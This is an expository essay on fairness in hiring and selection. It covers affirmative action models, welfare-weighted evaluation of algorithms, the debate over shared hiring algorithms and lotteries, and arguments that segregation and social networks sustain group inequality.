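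If policy is sighted, the cheapest way to reach the target is to subsidise group B's bids for positions and leave training alone. The subsidy equals the gap between the two groups' cut-offs, as the bonus does in the table above. A separate training subsidy would be redundant, because group B members who expect to get positions more easily already have more reason to train. Group A members have less reason to train, and both changes narrow the skill gap.

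That conclusion is weaker as advice than it looks. It requires people to foresee the subsidy correctly, and in the model, everyone who would gain from training can afford it. Fryer and Loury also assume that one person's training has no effect on anyone else. If trained people help their neighbours find work or learn a trade, that is an externality, and there is again a case for helping people earlier.

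A sighted policy may also affect how others see the people it helps. *Valuing Identity* (Fryer and Loury, 2010) notes that lowering group B's standard widens the gap between the average group A hire and the average group B hire, at least until training responds. In the worked example, the gap rises from 0.09 points to 0.50. Colleagues who judge people by their group's average would then have more reason to think less of group B, even though more of its members had jobs.

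A blind policy cannot lower the standard for one group alone, so it works differently. Fryer and Loury show that, under certain conditions on how productivity varies, the best blind rule gives everyone the same small chance of a position by lottery and guarantees a position to anyone whose productivity is above a high threshold. The lottery gives some positions to people with much lower productivity, among whom group B is more common, and the guarantee keeps the strongest candidates.

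Such a rule can greatly lower the scores of those hired. To satisfy the four-fifths rule in the worked example, the employer would have to hire everyone who scores above about 1.76 and give all other applicants about a 9% chance by lottery. The mean score of those hired would be about 0.25, compared with 1.47 under separate cut-offs. Equal selection rates would require a pure lottery, because any rule that favours higher scores favours group A, and the mean score would then fall to −0.25.

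A real employer or university knows more than a score, so it can do better than this by favouring traits more common in group B. *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006) finds that blind colleges shift weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that stand in for race. Using data from several selective colleges, it estimates that the short-run loss from being blind rather than sighted is comparable to the loss from ignoring standardised test scores. Blindness also limits equity irrelevance in practice, because a blind planner can keep an accurate prediction but cannot rank people by it within each group.

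This is now the relevant case for American universities because the Supreme Court has ruled race-conscious admissions unconstitutional, as *In defense of diversity statements in medical education* explains.

Under blind policy, either a general training subsidy or a tax on training can be worthwhile, depending on whether group B is better represented among people undecided about training or among people who only just get a position. If it is better represented among the undecided, a subsidy for everybody raises its share. Otherwise the subsidy mostly helps group A, and in the model a tax is better. Fryer and Loury suggest that a subsidy suits positions that are neither very hard to qualify for nor very plentiful. A government could hardly tax education on these grounds, but the result suggests that free training for all may widen the gap it is meant to close.

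### Judging a rule by what it does to people's lives

So far, benefit has meant output, with some people's output given more weight. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, think such reasoning often starts from the wrong premise. Many definitions of fairness require equal treatment for people of equal merit, where merit is whatever serves the decision-maker's aim. Under these definitions, an employer that predicts productivity perfectly and hires to maximize profit is fair, however unequal the result.

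In an example from Kasy (2024), *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, an algorithm passes over two employees for promotion because they may be less available outside normal hours. It predicts that Lakisha will have children and that Jamal will probably look after elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit. The predictions may well be right, and so may the testimony, by that definition of bias. But the definition does not address whether people with families to care for should lose promotions.

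Kasy and Abebe also show that making a rule fairer in this sense can increase inequality. In their example, half the people in each of two groups are productive, and one group starts with one unit of welfare less than the other. A job adds one unit to anyone's welfare. With a subsidy for hiring from the worse-off group, an employer hires all of that group and the productive half of the other, so welfare across the four quarters of the population is 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the government removes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people. Hiring is then fair because everybody hired has equal merit, but the welfare levels are 2, 1, 1 and 0.

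Part of that loss arises because the employer now hires half the population instead of three-quarters. If half the population has jobs in either case, giving all the jobs to the worse-off group would put everyone at 1, but half of those hired would be unproductive. The example therefore shows that merit-based fairness and equality can conflict, but not that equality is worth the lost output.

Their alternative is to estimate how a change in the rule affects the distribution of welfare in the whole population, within groups as well as between them. Someone first has to choose what counts as welfare, whose welfare matters and how to measure inequality. The effect of a small change is then roughly

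α · average of [Δw(x) · n(x)]

where α is the share of the population that the rule covers, Δw(x) is the change in the chance of a job for people with characteristics x, and n(x) is the estimated effect on the chosen measure of giving one of them a job.

Welfare weights enter through n(x), and they can depend on a person's circumstances instead of group membership. For example, if social welfare is the sum of the square roots of incomes, an extra dollar counts twice as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $40,000. The method also includes the job's benefit to the person hired, which may be large for somebody with no other offer, even if their output is ordinary.

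Kasy and Abebe compare the actual scores American defendants received from Compas, a program that predicts reoffending, with two hypothetical alternatives. One adjusts the scores by race, and the other predicts reoffending perfectly. The gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants is about 12 days with the adjustment and about 23 days under both the actual scores and perfect prediction. Perfect prediction satisfies their merit-based test of fairness, but it widens the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time from 25 days to 60.

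These estimates rely on the strong assumption that, once the researchers account for recorded facts such as age and prior offences, who gets a high score is effectively random. Many people would also think it right that those who reoffend spend longer in jail, so the wider spread is not clearly unjust. The comparison is stronger evidence that accuracy and equality are different things than that accuracy does harm.

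### Who sets the weights?

A hiring rule without explicit welfare weights can still favour some people's gains over others', so leaving the weights out does not avoid the objection that they let whoever sets them present a political preference as mathematics. Kasy and Abebe work backwards from a selection rule to the weights that would make it the best one. Suppose a job costs 10 to provide, and one candidate would gain 20 from it and another 5. A rule that hires only the second maximises welfare only if the second candidate's gains count at more than 2 and the first's at less than 0.5. The employer never chose these weights and may be thinking only of profit, but its decisions have the same effect as if it had. Kasy and Abebe treat such implied weights as a measure of social power.

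*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness must be a weighted sum of the two. Different weights can produce different verdicts on the same algorithm. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) offers one way to choose the weights, which is to judge a rule as if you did not know which of the affected people you would be. A cautious person in that position would give more weight to those who do badly. People differ in how cautious they are, so the thought experiment reduces their disagreement but does not end it. A legislature still has to choose the weights, and it is easier to hold to account if it does so openly.

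### The applicant who loses the job

Unequal cut-offs also have identifiable losers. In the worked example, 459 group A applicants score between 1.00 and 1.21, and each loses a job to someone from group B with a lower score. Kasy describes a similar complaint from John, a white student whom a university rejects while admitting others with lower predicted grades.

The answer depends on why the cut-offs differ. If reviews understate group B's work, a lower cut-off corrects an error, and John has lost to someone at least as good. If the scores are accurate, he has lost to a weaker candidate. A benefit to society may outweigh his complaint, but it does not remove it. When scores are nearly equal, the best applicant's claim to the job is already weak, as the case for lotteries suggests, so a bonus of 0.1 is much easier to defend than one of 0.5.

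Group membership is also a crude sign of need, since a well-off member of group B gets the lower cut-off and a poor member of group A doesn't. Rambachan and colleagues note that their rule still works if the weights vary with other characteristics, so a planner could favour applicants who have been unemployed for a long time or who live in poor neighbourhoods. This would answer some of John's complaint, but it would require more data about applicants' lives.

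A planner who aims only for equal selection rates also has to justify that goal. Kasy points out that if one group starts out worse off, giving both groups jobs at the same rate leaves that difference in place, and that equal welfare would require hiring more of the worse-off group.

### Can a planner know the costs?

The models in this section leave out much of how hiring affects outsiders. Kasy assumes, for simplicity, that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's welfare. Rambachan and colleagues count only the outcomes of the people selected. Both approaches can take the distribution of jobs into account, but neither estimates the value of having an employed friend or the effect of one firm's hiring on another's. A planner can add a term for such effects but must then estimate its size.

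Studying one employer may not be enough. Suppose two lenders each approve half of group A and half of group B. If they approve opposite halves of group A but the same half of group B, everyone in group A gets an offer and half of group B gets none. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) proves that lenders who are each fair on their own can be unfair together in this way, and that making a biased lender fairer can worsen the overall result. Markets also change, so a bonus that suits this year's market may be wrong next year. *Fairness Drift* (2026) discusses research in which the market around an algorithm, rather than the algorithm itself, produces an apparent bias.

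Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. This is a good reason to distrust equal selection rates as a goal in themselves. It is a weaker objection to Kasy and Abebe, who want to measure what happens to people directly, though it suggests that this will be hard to measure.

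A planner may not need to know exactly how much good it does to move a job to group B before acting. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.25 moves nearly half as many jobs as equal selection rates would and loses about a quarter as much output. This gives a planner reason to start with a small bonus, which risks little, as long as they are confident that moving a job does some good rather than harm.

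## The case against one rule for many employers

Welfare weights don't change the order within each group, so someone who ranks near the bottom of group B will rank there for every employer that uses the same prediction, whatever bonus the group receives. Some critics of hiring software think it is wrong for a single rule to control access to work, even if the rule treats all groups equally.

Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. One firm after another rejected Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition. Systemic rejection occurs when every employer a person applies to rejects them.

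### From one odd rule to many

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman start with a single employer whose rule is arbitrary, meaning that it doesn't serve even the employer's own aims. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a firm's records all happened to be poor workers, and its software now rejects everyone from that college. Creel and Hellman think this is unfortunate but wrongs nobody, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting people for their race, however, wrongs them whether or not it suits the firm.

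Machine learning easily produces arbitrary rules. One medical program that appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which ambulance scanners stamped on their images, because patients who came by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia. A hiring model can rely on an equally irrelevant fact. If only one firm uses the model, an applicant it rejects can go elsewhere, but if most firms in a sector use it, the same fact shuts the applicant out of a whole line of work.

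Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion at that scale needs a justification, because losing access to so much work does serious harm on almost any moral view. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and the benefit of an accurate rule to employers may not be enough when the harm is severe. Treating groups equally doesn't remove the problem, since a model can meet the usual statistical tests of fairness and still misjudge the same few individuals at every employer that uses it. Creel and Hellman would like the state to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they doubt that this would be enough, because rival vendors' models tend to make similar mistakes when they are trained on similar data.

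Creel (2025), in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, asks whether such exclusion is unfair even when it has nothing to do with bias against a group. Hedden and Raghavan report a version of her argument that draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the moral theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. Creel thinks people shut out by a shared rule could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion. The alternative can't just move the exclusion to other people, who could then object on the same grounds. Creel proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so the strength of her argument depends on the evidence that randomness would leave fewer people out.

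### Fishkin's bottlenecks

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin has a more general theory of what is wrong with a single route to success, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies to software. Fishkin begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors and chooses them by a contest at age sixteen. Warriors' children usually win because they eat better and train more. Suppose the society then sends every child to a warrior academy from birth. Everyone now has the same preparation, but a child with a gift for carpentry and a poor throwing arm still has no way to a good life. Any flaw in the contest also affects everybody, including children who would have made good warriors but lack the skills it measures.

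Fishkin calls a narrow place of this kind a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, which he calls pervasiveness, and on how strict it is, from an absolute bar to a strong or weak preference. The warrior contest is as pervasive and strict as possible. One firm's entrance test may be just as strict but affects few jobs. If most firms adopt the same test, it becomes pervasive too, even though no firm has made its test harder.

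Fishkin judges a bottleneck's legitimacy (how well its users can justify it) separately from its severity. A well-justified test that controls access to most jobs can deserve more concern than a poorly justified one that controls access to a few. Someone can therefore object to a shared hiring rule without finding any error in it.

Fishkin's theory also requires much more than a change in hiring. He wants a society to value many different things, to make its rewards depend less on beating other people, and to have many paths and many authorities. Varying the rules across employers would do little for the young carpenter if only warriors earned a decent living.

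### Using different criteria

Employers could loosen a bottleneck by judging people on different things. One firm might give more weight to particular skills and another to hiring locally. A firm could also let applicants explain gaps in their work history, which may be due to illness or childcare. Jain and colleagues point out that a single employer may see no harm in rejecting people with such gaps, because it doesn't know that its competitors reject them too. They want a regulator to collect results from many firms and look for people who are rejected by all of them.

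Jain and colleagues argue that variety in models, criteria or decision-makers is valuable only if it gives many kinds of people a real chance. They imagine a rich society in which a single authority uses one algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% every year. Nearly everyone there has good opportunities, despite the single rule. But if ten firms use ten algorithms that all pick the same people, they offer no more opportunity than one algorithm would. This can easily happen, since going to a bad school may lower both a person's coding test score and their university grade. Where different criteria produce the same rejections, Jain and colleagues favour adding randomness.

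### Lotteries near the cut-off

Creel and Hellman give an example in which choosing between models at random doesn't make an employer's hiring less accurate. Ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model picks nine of them and misses Juan, while another picks nine and misses Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so a firm has no reason to prefer either. If every firm uses the model that misses Juan, he never makes a shortlist. If each firm instead picks one of the two models at random, his chance of missing five shortlists in a row is 1 in 32. Alice's chance rises from zero to the same 1 in 32.

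John Broome's philosophical case for lotteries doesn't depend on the models making mistakes. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argues that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness calls for a random choice. If two patients would benefit equally from one kidney, adding up benefits gives no reason to toss a coin instead of handing the kidney to one of them. Broome's explanation rests on claims, which are reasons for giving someone a good that are also duties owed to that person. According to Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the core of the theory is that equal claims should get equal treatment. Throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, since neither patient would get anything, but the waste would outweigh the fairness. A coin toss is the next fairest option because it gives the patients equal chances, though only one gets the kidney.

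Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, he finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance at all. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, write the chance of person i in a single draw as

w_i = c_i / (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)

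where c_i is the strength of that person's claim. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 49%, and survival measures their claims, those are also their chances in the lottery. Giving the kidney to the likeliest survivor would make the chances 100% and 0%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In Jain and colleagues' version, two patients have a 99% and a 1% chance of survival, and the patient with the 1% chance wins. Others doubt that anyone can measure claims precisely enough to set the weights. Sharadin replies that this difficulty does not undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. But an employer still has to put a number on each claim, and a predicted score may be a poor measure of it.

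In response to Hooker, Jain and colleagues limit the lottery to applicants near the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, their main design gives 125 places to the top 125 people and fills the other 125 by lottery from the next 250, with better odds for higher scores. The remaining 625 applicants have no chance of a place. In a simulation, this lowered the expected value of the decision-makers' choices by about 2%. When more than two decision-makers chose from the same pool, the share of applicants rejected by everyone fell by over 20%.

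They also tested the design on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. The lottery reduced performance by 0.8%. Without the lottery, about 63% of the people in the quarter with the highest predicted risk stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44% of people overall. Because the model is wrong so often, there is little reason to let small differences in score decide who gets help.

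Some research funders already use partial lotteries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) criticises the usual design, which sorts applicants into three tiers, because a tiny change in score can move an applicant between tiers. In the example with 250 places, the person ranked 375th has slightly less than a 50% chance, while the person ranked 376th has none. A smoother rule would raise the chance gradually with the score.

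In the simulation, one person can receive places from several decision-makers, as happens with interviews. If two firms each interview 25 of the same 100 people, 75 people get no interview when the firms choose the same 25, but only 50 get none when the firms choose different people. If each firm instead hires 25 people and nobody can hold two jobs, 50 people get jobs whether or not the firms prefer the same candidates.

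### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan base their main reply on this fact about jobs. They consider three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one vacancy each. Firm 1 hires its favourite, then firm 2 hires whichever remaining candidate it ranks higher. Nobody knows anything about the rules in advance, so every ranking is equally likely.

There are six ways to rank three people. If the firms share a ranking, they hire the top two, so C goes without a job only when C comes last. That happens in two of the six rankings, A-B-C and B-A-C. If the firms rank independently, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings, and C can go without a job in the following ways.

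| Firm 1's favourite | Rankings for firm 1 | What firm 2 must prefer for C to lose | Rankings for firm 2 | Pairs in which C loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B to C | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | A to C | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | C already has a job | 0 | 0 |

C loses in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next. The runner-up at firm 1 gets the job at firm 2 because firm 1 has already hired the favourite.

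This weakens Creel's contractualist argument as applied to jobs. Suppose C learns that the shared ranking puts C last. C would much prefer firm 2 to make its own ranking, which would give C an even chance. But C could get that job only if A or B didn't, and Creel's condition rules out an alternative that moves the exclusion to someone else.

The reply holds only if the number of filled vacancies stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that firms with a shared rule may all pursue the same few people, so some searches fail and jobs stay empty. They see no reason to expect a large effect on unemployment, but they have no data on it. Their reply also doesn't apply where one person can win everything. If all film juries used one ranking, the same actor could take every prize. College places and loans are more like jobs, since a student attends one college at a time and a lender has a limited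 amount to lend.

### Whether a group loses everywhere

A shared rule might still be more likely than separate rules to shut out a whole group. Suppose 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten of them from the same group. If the firms share a rule that ranks those ten last, none of them gets work. It seems far less likely that 90 separate rules would all rank them last. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate rules can shut people out without ranking them last. Someone could come second on all 90 lists and get nothing, if each firm ranked a different person first.

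Whether a shared rule is riskier than separate rules depends on what we know about the rules. If we know nothing, any ten people are equally likely to be the ones without jobs under either system. If we know every available rule puts some group at the very bottom, a shared rule is certain to shut out a group, while separate rules may not. If we know no rule is that biased, a shared rule cannot shut out a whole group, but separate rules might. Hedden and Raghavan find none of these cases clearly more realistic than the others.

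A bias can matter even when it doesn't exclude a group entirely. Suppose that in the two-firm example, no rule ever ranks C first, and the four remaining rankings are equally likely. With a shared ranking, C is not hired in two cases out of four. With separate rankings, firm 1 never hires C, and firm 2 prefers C to the remaining rival in only one ranking out of four, so C is not hired in 12 cases out of 16. Separate rules are worse for C here because both firms have the same bias. If only one firm were biased, C would not be hired half the time, the same as with the shared ranking.

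Evidence suggests that human employers' biases overlap. Jain and colleagues' work on bottlenecks cites decades of studies in which employers discriminated against racial minorities and women, with little improvement over 25 years. These employers had no common algorithm, so replacing shared software with separate managers could leave the same groups at a disadvantage. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single rule may make discrimination easier to find, since with many rules the outcome also depends on things such as which firm hires first.

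### Chances and unequal claims

Critics can accept that a shared rule leaves the number of jobs unchanged and still object that it gives some people no chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate rules may give them none either. If each firm's ranking and the order of hiring are fixed, so is the result, and chance plays a part only if one of them can vary. Suppose firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and firm 2 ranks them A-C-B. If firm 1 hires first, A and C get jobs, and if firm 2 hires first, A and B do. If the firms shared a ranking, the same two people would get jobs in either order.

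They also doubt that fairness calls for lotteries in hiring. Candidates differ in merit, so their claims to the job are unequal. Broome asserts that people with weaker claims still deserve some chance, but gives no argument for this. Perhaps fairness only requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

Even if Broome is right, giving everybody some chance can be less fair than giving some people none. Suppose one candidate's claim merits a 90% chance and another's 10%. Always picking the first candidate is off by 10 percentage points for each, while a coin toss is off by 40. But this result depends on a large gap between the claims. If the right chances are 51% and 49%, always picking the first is off by 49 points and a coin toss by one. Predictions of job performance are weak enough that the claims of many people near a cut-off are probably closer to 51% and 49% than to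 90% and 10%.

That supports a lottery among close candidates, as Carey also proposed, but not separate rules. Firms could all use one algorithm and each make its own random draw near the cut-off. Creel and Hellman would be content with this, since they object to applicants getting the same result everywhere. The draws would spread the risk of rejection among people with nearly equal scores, though they would not create jobs.

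### The same losers every year

We also can't learn much about long-term unemployment from a single round of hiring. Suppose all jobs last a year and everyone then applies again. If employers share a ranking that never changes, the same people go without work every time. If each employer has its own ranking, different people might go without work each year even if the rankings never change, because the firms may hire in a different order.

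Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent rule takes account of recent performance and new qualifications, so rankings do change. When they do, separate rules can be slower than a shared rule to let someone new in. Suppose firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and firm 2 ranks them C-B-A. Firm 1 hires A and firm 2 hires C. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, so firm 1 hires C, firm 2 hires A, and B loses again. If the firms had shared the ranking A-B-C and then reversed it, C would have lost in the first year and A in the second. Together, separate rules may also identify the best people more accurately, which could mean hiring the same people every year.

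This shows that a shared rule need not produce permanent losers, but rankings in the example can change freely. In practice, a rule may mark people down for a health condition that may not go away, or for a gap in employment that grows while they are out of work. Updating the ranking every year would not help them. Separate rules would help them only if some firms did not count these facts against them.

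An applicant's claim to a job can rest on need as well as merit, but a prediction of success does not measure need. Someone who already has a job usually needs the next one less, so if employers took need into account, the same people would not always have the strongest claims.

### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared rule makes effort pointless. When firms use separate rules, a rejected applicant can rewrite a CV or practise for interviews before trying again. If firms pass on an old score, these efforts don't help. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared rule can take account of things people can change, such as education. Separate rules also reward people for sending more applications, which favours those with money and time to spare.

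A change in selection rules can give some people more control over their prospects and others less, as college entrance exams illustrate. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half accept only the ACT. Students who prepare for both can apply everywhere. If every college then accepts either exam, students can take whichever one suits them and still apply everywhere, but those who could manage both lose their advantage.

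A single rule could encourage gaming, which means raising a score without getting better at the job. Suppose an hour of tricks adds 3 points under one rule and nothing under the others, while an hour of study adds 1 point under every rule. If all firms use the rule that tricks work on, an applicant gains more from tricks. If ten firms each use a different rule, an hour of study adds 10 points in total and an hour of tricks adds 3, though an applicant who cares about only one firm may still prefer tricks. If the firms shared the average of all ten rules, an hour of tricks would add only 0.3 points and an hour of study would add 1. A shared rule can therefore discourage gaming if it draws on enough different measures.

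None of this addresses Fishkin's objection that, although children in the warrior society can work hard and improve their scores, only one kind of effort is rewarded.

### Screening before hiring

Hedden and Raghavan's replies assume that software does all the hiring and that each firm works down a full ranking until it fills its vacancies. They regard this as the most extreme form of monoculture and reason that if it is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. But real software often only decides whose application a person will read. Under a fixed cut-off like the one at pymetrics, applicants who score below it may not advance even after those above it have found jobs.

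So screening can do harm that a full ranking would not. Suppose 100 people apply for 60 jobs and every firm uses a screen that passes the same 50. Ten jobs stay empty until some firm lowers its cut-off. If each of 60 firms had its own screen, nearly everyone would pass at least one, and the firms could fill all the jobs. But a firm with an empty job has good reason to lower its cut-off, and with thousands of applicants the shortage would rarely arise.

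More often, the firms would fill all their jobs, but a shared screen would leave more people without any human consideration. Creel counts this as a loss of opportunity in itself. Hedden and Raghavan compare an applicant who is screened out to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring practice and confidence, and that human consideration might be worth spreading more evenly for its own sake. But they think being considered is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if that person never finds out.

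The comparison works for an applicant who could have passed with a better application, but it is less convincing for someone like Behm if the software marked him down for a condition he could not change. Bommasani and colleagues have data on how often one vendor's models repeatedly reject the same people, but a count of rejections cannot show how many of those people could have avoided them.

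## The case that segregation is itself an injustice

Two groups can earn the same but work almost entirely apart. Suppose group A holds every job in a city's banks, group B holds every job in its hospitals, pay is equal and everyone has work. Some philosophers and economists would still object to this segregation, because a job also affects whom people know, what they learn from each other and whether they deal with one another as equals.

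### Contacts and equal standing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), argues that segregation is a main cause of inequality between groups. She writes mostly about Black and white Americans. Segregation cuts a disadvantaged group off from public and private resources, from chances to learn valued skills, and from the networks that lead to jobs, business deals and political influence. It makes wealth harder to build and credit harder to get. It also strengthens stereotypes about the group, which lead to discrimination.

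Anderson gives the example of a middle-class Black family choosing a house. The family can afford a white neighbourhood but expects hostile neighbours, and most of that hostility would be legal. So the family buys in a poorer Black neighbourhood. Formally, it has freely turned down an opportunity, but it now lives apart from the people who pass on news of better jobs. Anderson thinks Black Americans would have a just complaint about this even if the government narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions, because they would still lack equal access to the better ones.

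Anderson also argues that segregation damages democracy. Separate groups find it harder to form coalitions, and politicians find it easier to set them against each other. Officials can harm a segregated community without answering to it, and they know less about how their decisions affect it. Krishnamurthy, in *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, summarises the ideal as citizens meeting as equals in every institution of civil society, and on voluntary terms in private life. The city of banks and hospitals falls short of this even with equal pay, because nobody who decides on loans has a colleague from group B to point out how a new lending policy would affect that group.

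The argument about contacts would be much weaker if separate groups had equal resources. The argument about democracy would not, so only it comes close to showing that segregation is wrong in itself.

Loury (1999), in *Social Exclusion and Ethnic Groups*, reports a comparison of American cities in which the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser estimated that a 13% fall in segregation would remove about a third of the gap between Black and white residents in schooling, employment and earnings. *Inequality is rising where social network segregation interacts with urban topology* likewise links segregated friendships to growing inequality. Cutler and Glaeser's estimate is large, but segregated cities may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for. The estimate also concerns residential segregation, and segregation at work may have a larger or smaller effect.

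### Why count groups as well as persons?

Economists often assume that the pattern of incomes matters but not who has which income, an assumption they call anonymity. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 people are poor. Anonymity implies that it makes no difference whether the 20 come from both groups or all from group B.

The economist Glenn Loury has spent much of his career explaining why inequality between groups matters, starting with his doctoral thesis in 1976 and continuing in *Why Should We Care about Group Inequality?* (1987) and *Who Cares about Racial Inequality?* (2000). Loury accepts that the race of an isolated individual is ethically irrelevant, but nobody grows up in isolation. People develop within social networks, and he writes that "opportunity travels along the synapses of these networks." A parent's attention, the ambitions of friends and a neighbour's offer of a summer job all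 help to produce a capable adult, and nobody can simply buy them.

Poor children in the imaginary town will often have better-off relatives and neighbours if both groups have some poor members. They will have far fewer if all the poor belong to group B and people mix mainly within their own group. Two towns with the same incomes today can therefore offer their children different chances.

On this argument, inequality between groups matters because of how it affects individuals. Loury says he is not arguing for group rights or for compensation for what happened to people's ancestors, so people who reject both can still accept his reasoning. But the argument depends on segregation. If everyone mixed freely, the two towns would offer much the same chances, and a defender of anonymity could go back to counting individuals without regard to group.

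Loury also argues that segregation can harm the work itself. An army in which Black soldiers make up a third of the enlisted ranks but only 3% of officers is likely to function poorly, and a nearly all-white police force in a mixed city is likely to face trouble the next time officers subdue a Black motorist. Some of the people harmed are soldiers and residents who never applied for the jobs. A critic could answer that employers shouldn't cater to people who see the world in racial terms. Loury agrees that some racial attitudes, such as support for segregation, deserve no deference, but he thinks others are facts about the society that an institution has to work with.

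### Today's hires and tomorrow's applicants

Many employers help shape these networks by finding new staff through their current staff. In *Why Should We Care About Racial Inequality Per Se* (1999), a talk published by Santa Clara University, Loury describes a study of low-wage work in New York by the sociologist Roger Waldinger, who asked why immigrants held factory jobs that poor Black residents didn't get. Waldinger found that employers relied on current workers to bring in new ones, often cousins or family friends from the same country. Skill mattered little, since almost anyone who turned up every day could do the work. Loury adds that stigma also counted against Black New Yorkers.

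Referrals can greatly increase the effect of a cut-off. In the earlier two-group example, a cut-off of 1.0 gives group B 30% of the jobs when equal numbers apply from each group. Now suppose the firm replaces all its staff each round and finds every applicant by referral, and workers refer someone from their own group four times in five. In the second round, group B makes up 38% of applicants and 20% of those hired. Its share of jobs falls to 17%, then 15%, and settles at about 14%, even though the cut-off and both groups' scores stay the same.

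Real firms keep most of their staff and advertise some jobs, so the effect would be slower and smaller. Referrals alone also don't sustain a gap. If both groups began to pass the test at the same rate, group B's share would rise from 14% to 29% in one round and 37% in the next, and would approach half. The gap lasts only if workers never refer anyone from the other group or something else keeps the groups' scores apart.

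### A gap that outlasts discrimination

That something else might be a person's contacts. In a model that the economists Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi published in 2014, a skill is easier to learn when more of a person's contacts have it. Loury (2013), in *The Superficial Morality of Color Blindness*, draws on this joint work to argue that equal opportunity may not be enough.

In the simplest version, everyone has the same ability, anyone can borrow to pay for training, and employers pay all skilled workers alike. People decide whether to train when they are young and work when they are old. Let x_A and x_B be the shares of older people in each group who are skilled, and let β be group B's share of the population. Young people draw a fraction η of their contacts from older members of their own group and the rest at random from all older people. For someone in group B, the share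 of contacts who are skilled is

σ_B = η · x_B + (1 − η) · [(1 − β) · x_A + β · x_B]

For group A, x_A replaces x_B in the first term. The groups have entirely separate contacts at η = 1 and mix fully at η = 0. Young people break even on training when the skilled share of their contacts is σ*, so they train if their share is higher and don't if it is lower.

Suppose that discrimination once kept everyone in group B from training while everyone in group A trained, and that the discrimination has now ended. With x_A = 1 and x_B = 0, the shares are

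σ_A = η + (1 − η)(1 − β)

σ_B = (1 − η)(1 − β)

If σ_A is above σ* and σ_B is below it, the young in each group choose as their elders did, and so does every later generation. Solving these two conditions for η shows that the gap persists when η is greater than both

1 − σ* / (1 − β)  and  1 − (1 − σ*) / β

For example, suppose training adds $10,000 to a person's earnings and costs $14,000, minus $100 for each percentage point of their contacts who are skilled. Training then pays off when more than 40% of their contacts are skilled. The table starts from a generation in which all of group A and none of group B trained.

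| Group B's share of population | η | Skilled contacts, A | Skilled contacts, B | Who trains next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 92% | 32% | Group A only |
| 20% | 0.4 | 88% | 48% | Everyone |
| 70% | 0.2 | 44% | 24% | Group A only |
| 70% | 0.1 | 37% | 27% | Nobody |

In the first row, training costs $4,800 in group A and $10,800 in group B. Young people in group B are right not to pay $10,800 for a gain of $10,000, even though they are as able as anyone in group A and no employer would treat them worse. When group B is 20% of the population, the threshold is η = 0.5, below which the gap closes in one generation.

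### When integration raises skills and when it lowers them

The last row of the table is the awkward case, because integration there brings equality by stopping everyone from training. Under full mixing, everyone has the same share of skilled contacts, which is group A's share of the population, 1 − β. If that share is above σ* (β < 1 − σ*), enough integration leads everyone to train. If it is below σ* (β > 1 − σ*), too few of group A's contacts are skilled to make training worthwhile, and both groups end up without skills. Other things equal, integration is therefore more likely to raise skills where the disadvantaged group is a small minority, as in the United States, than where it is a large majority, as in South Africa.

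Training is unlikely to collapse completely, because employers would pay more for skilled workers as they became scarce. Abilities also vary, and *Segregation, Education Cost, and Group Inequality* (2023), which builds on the same model, notes that people with more ability are more likely to invest in skills, as are those from better-placed communities. Some members of group B would therefore train despite having few skilled contacts.

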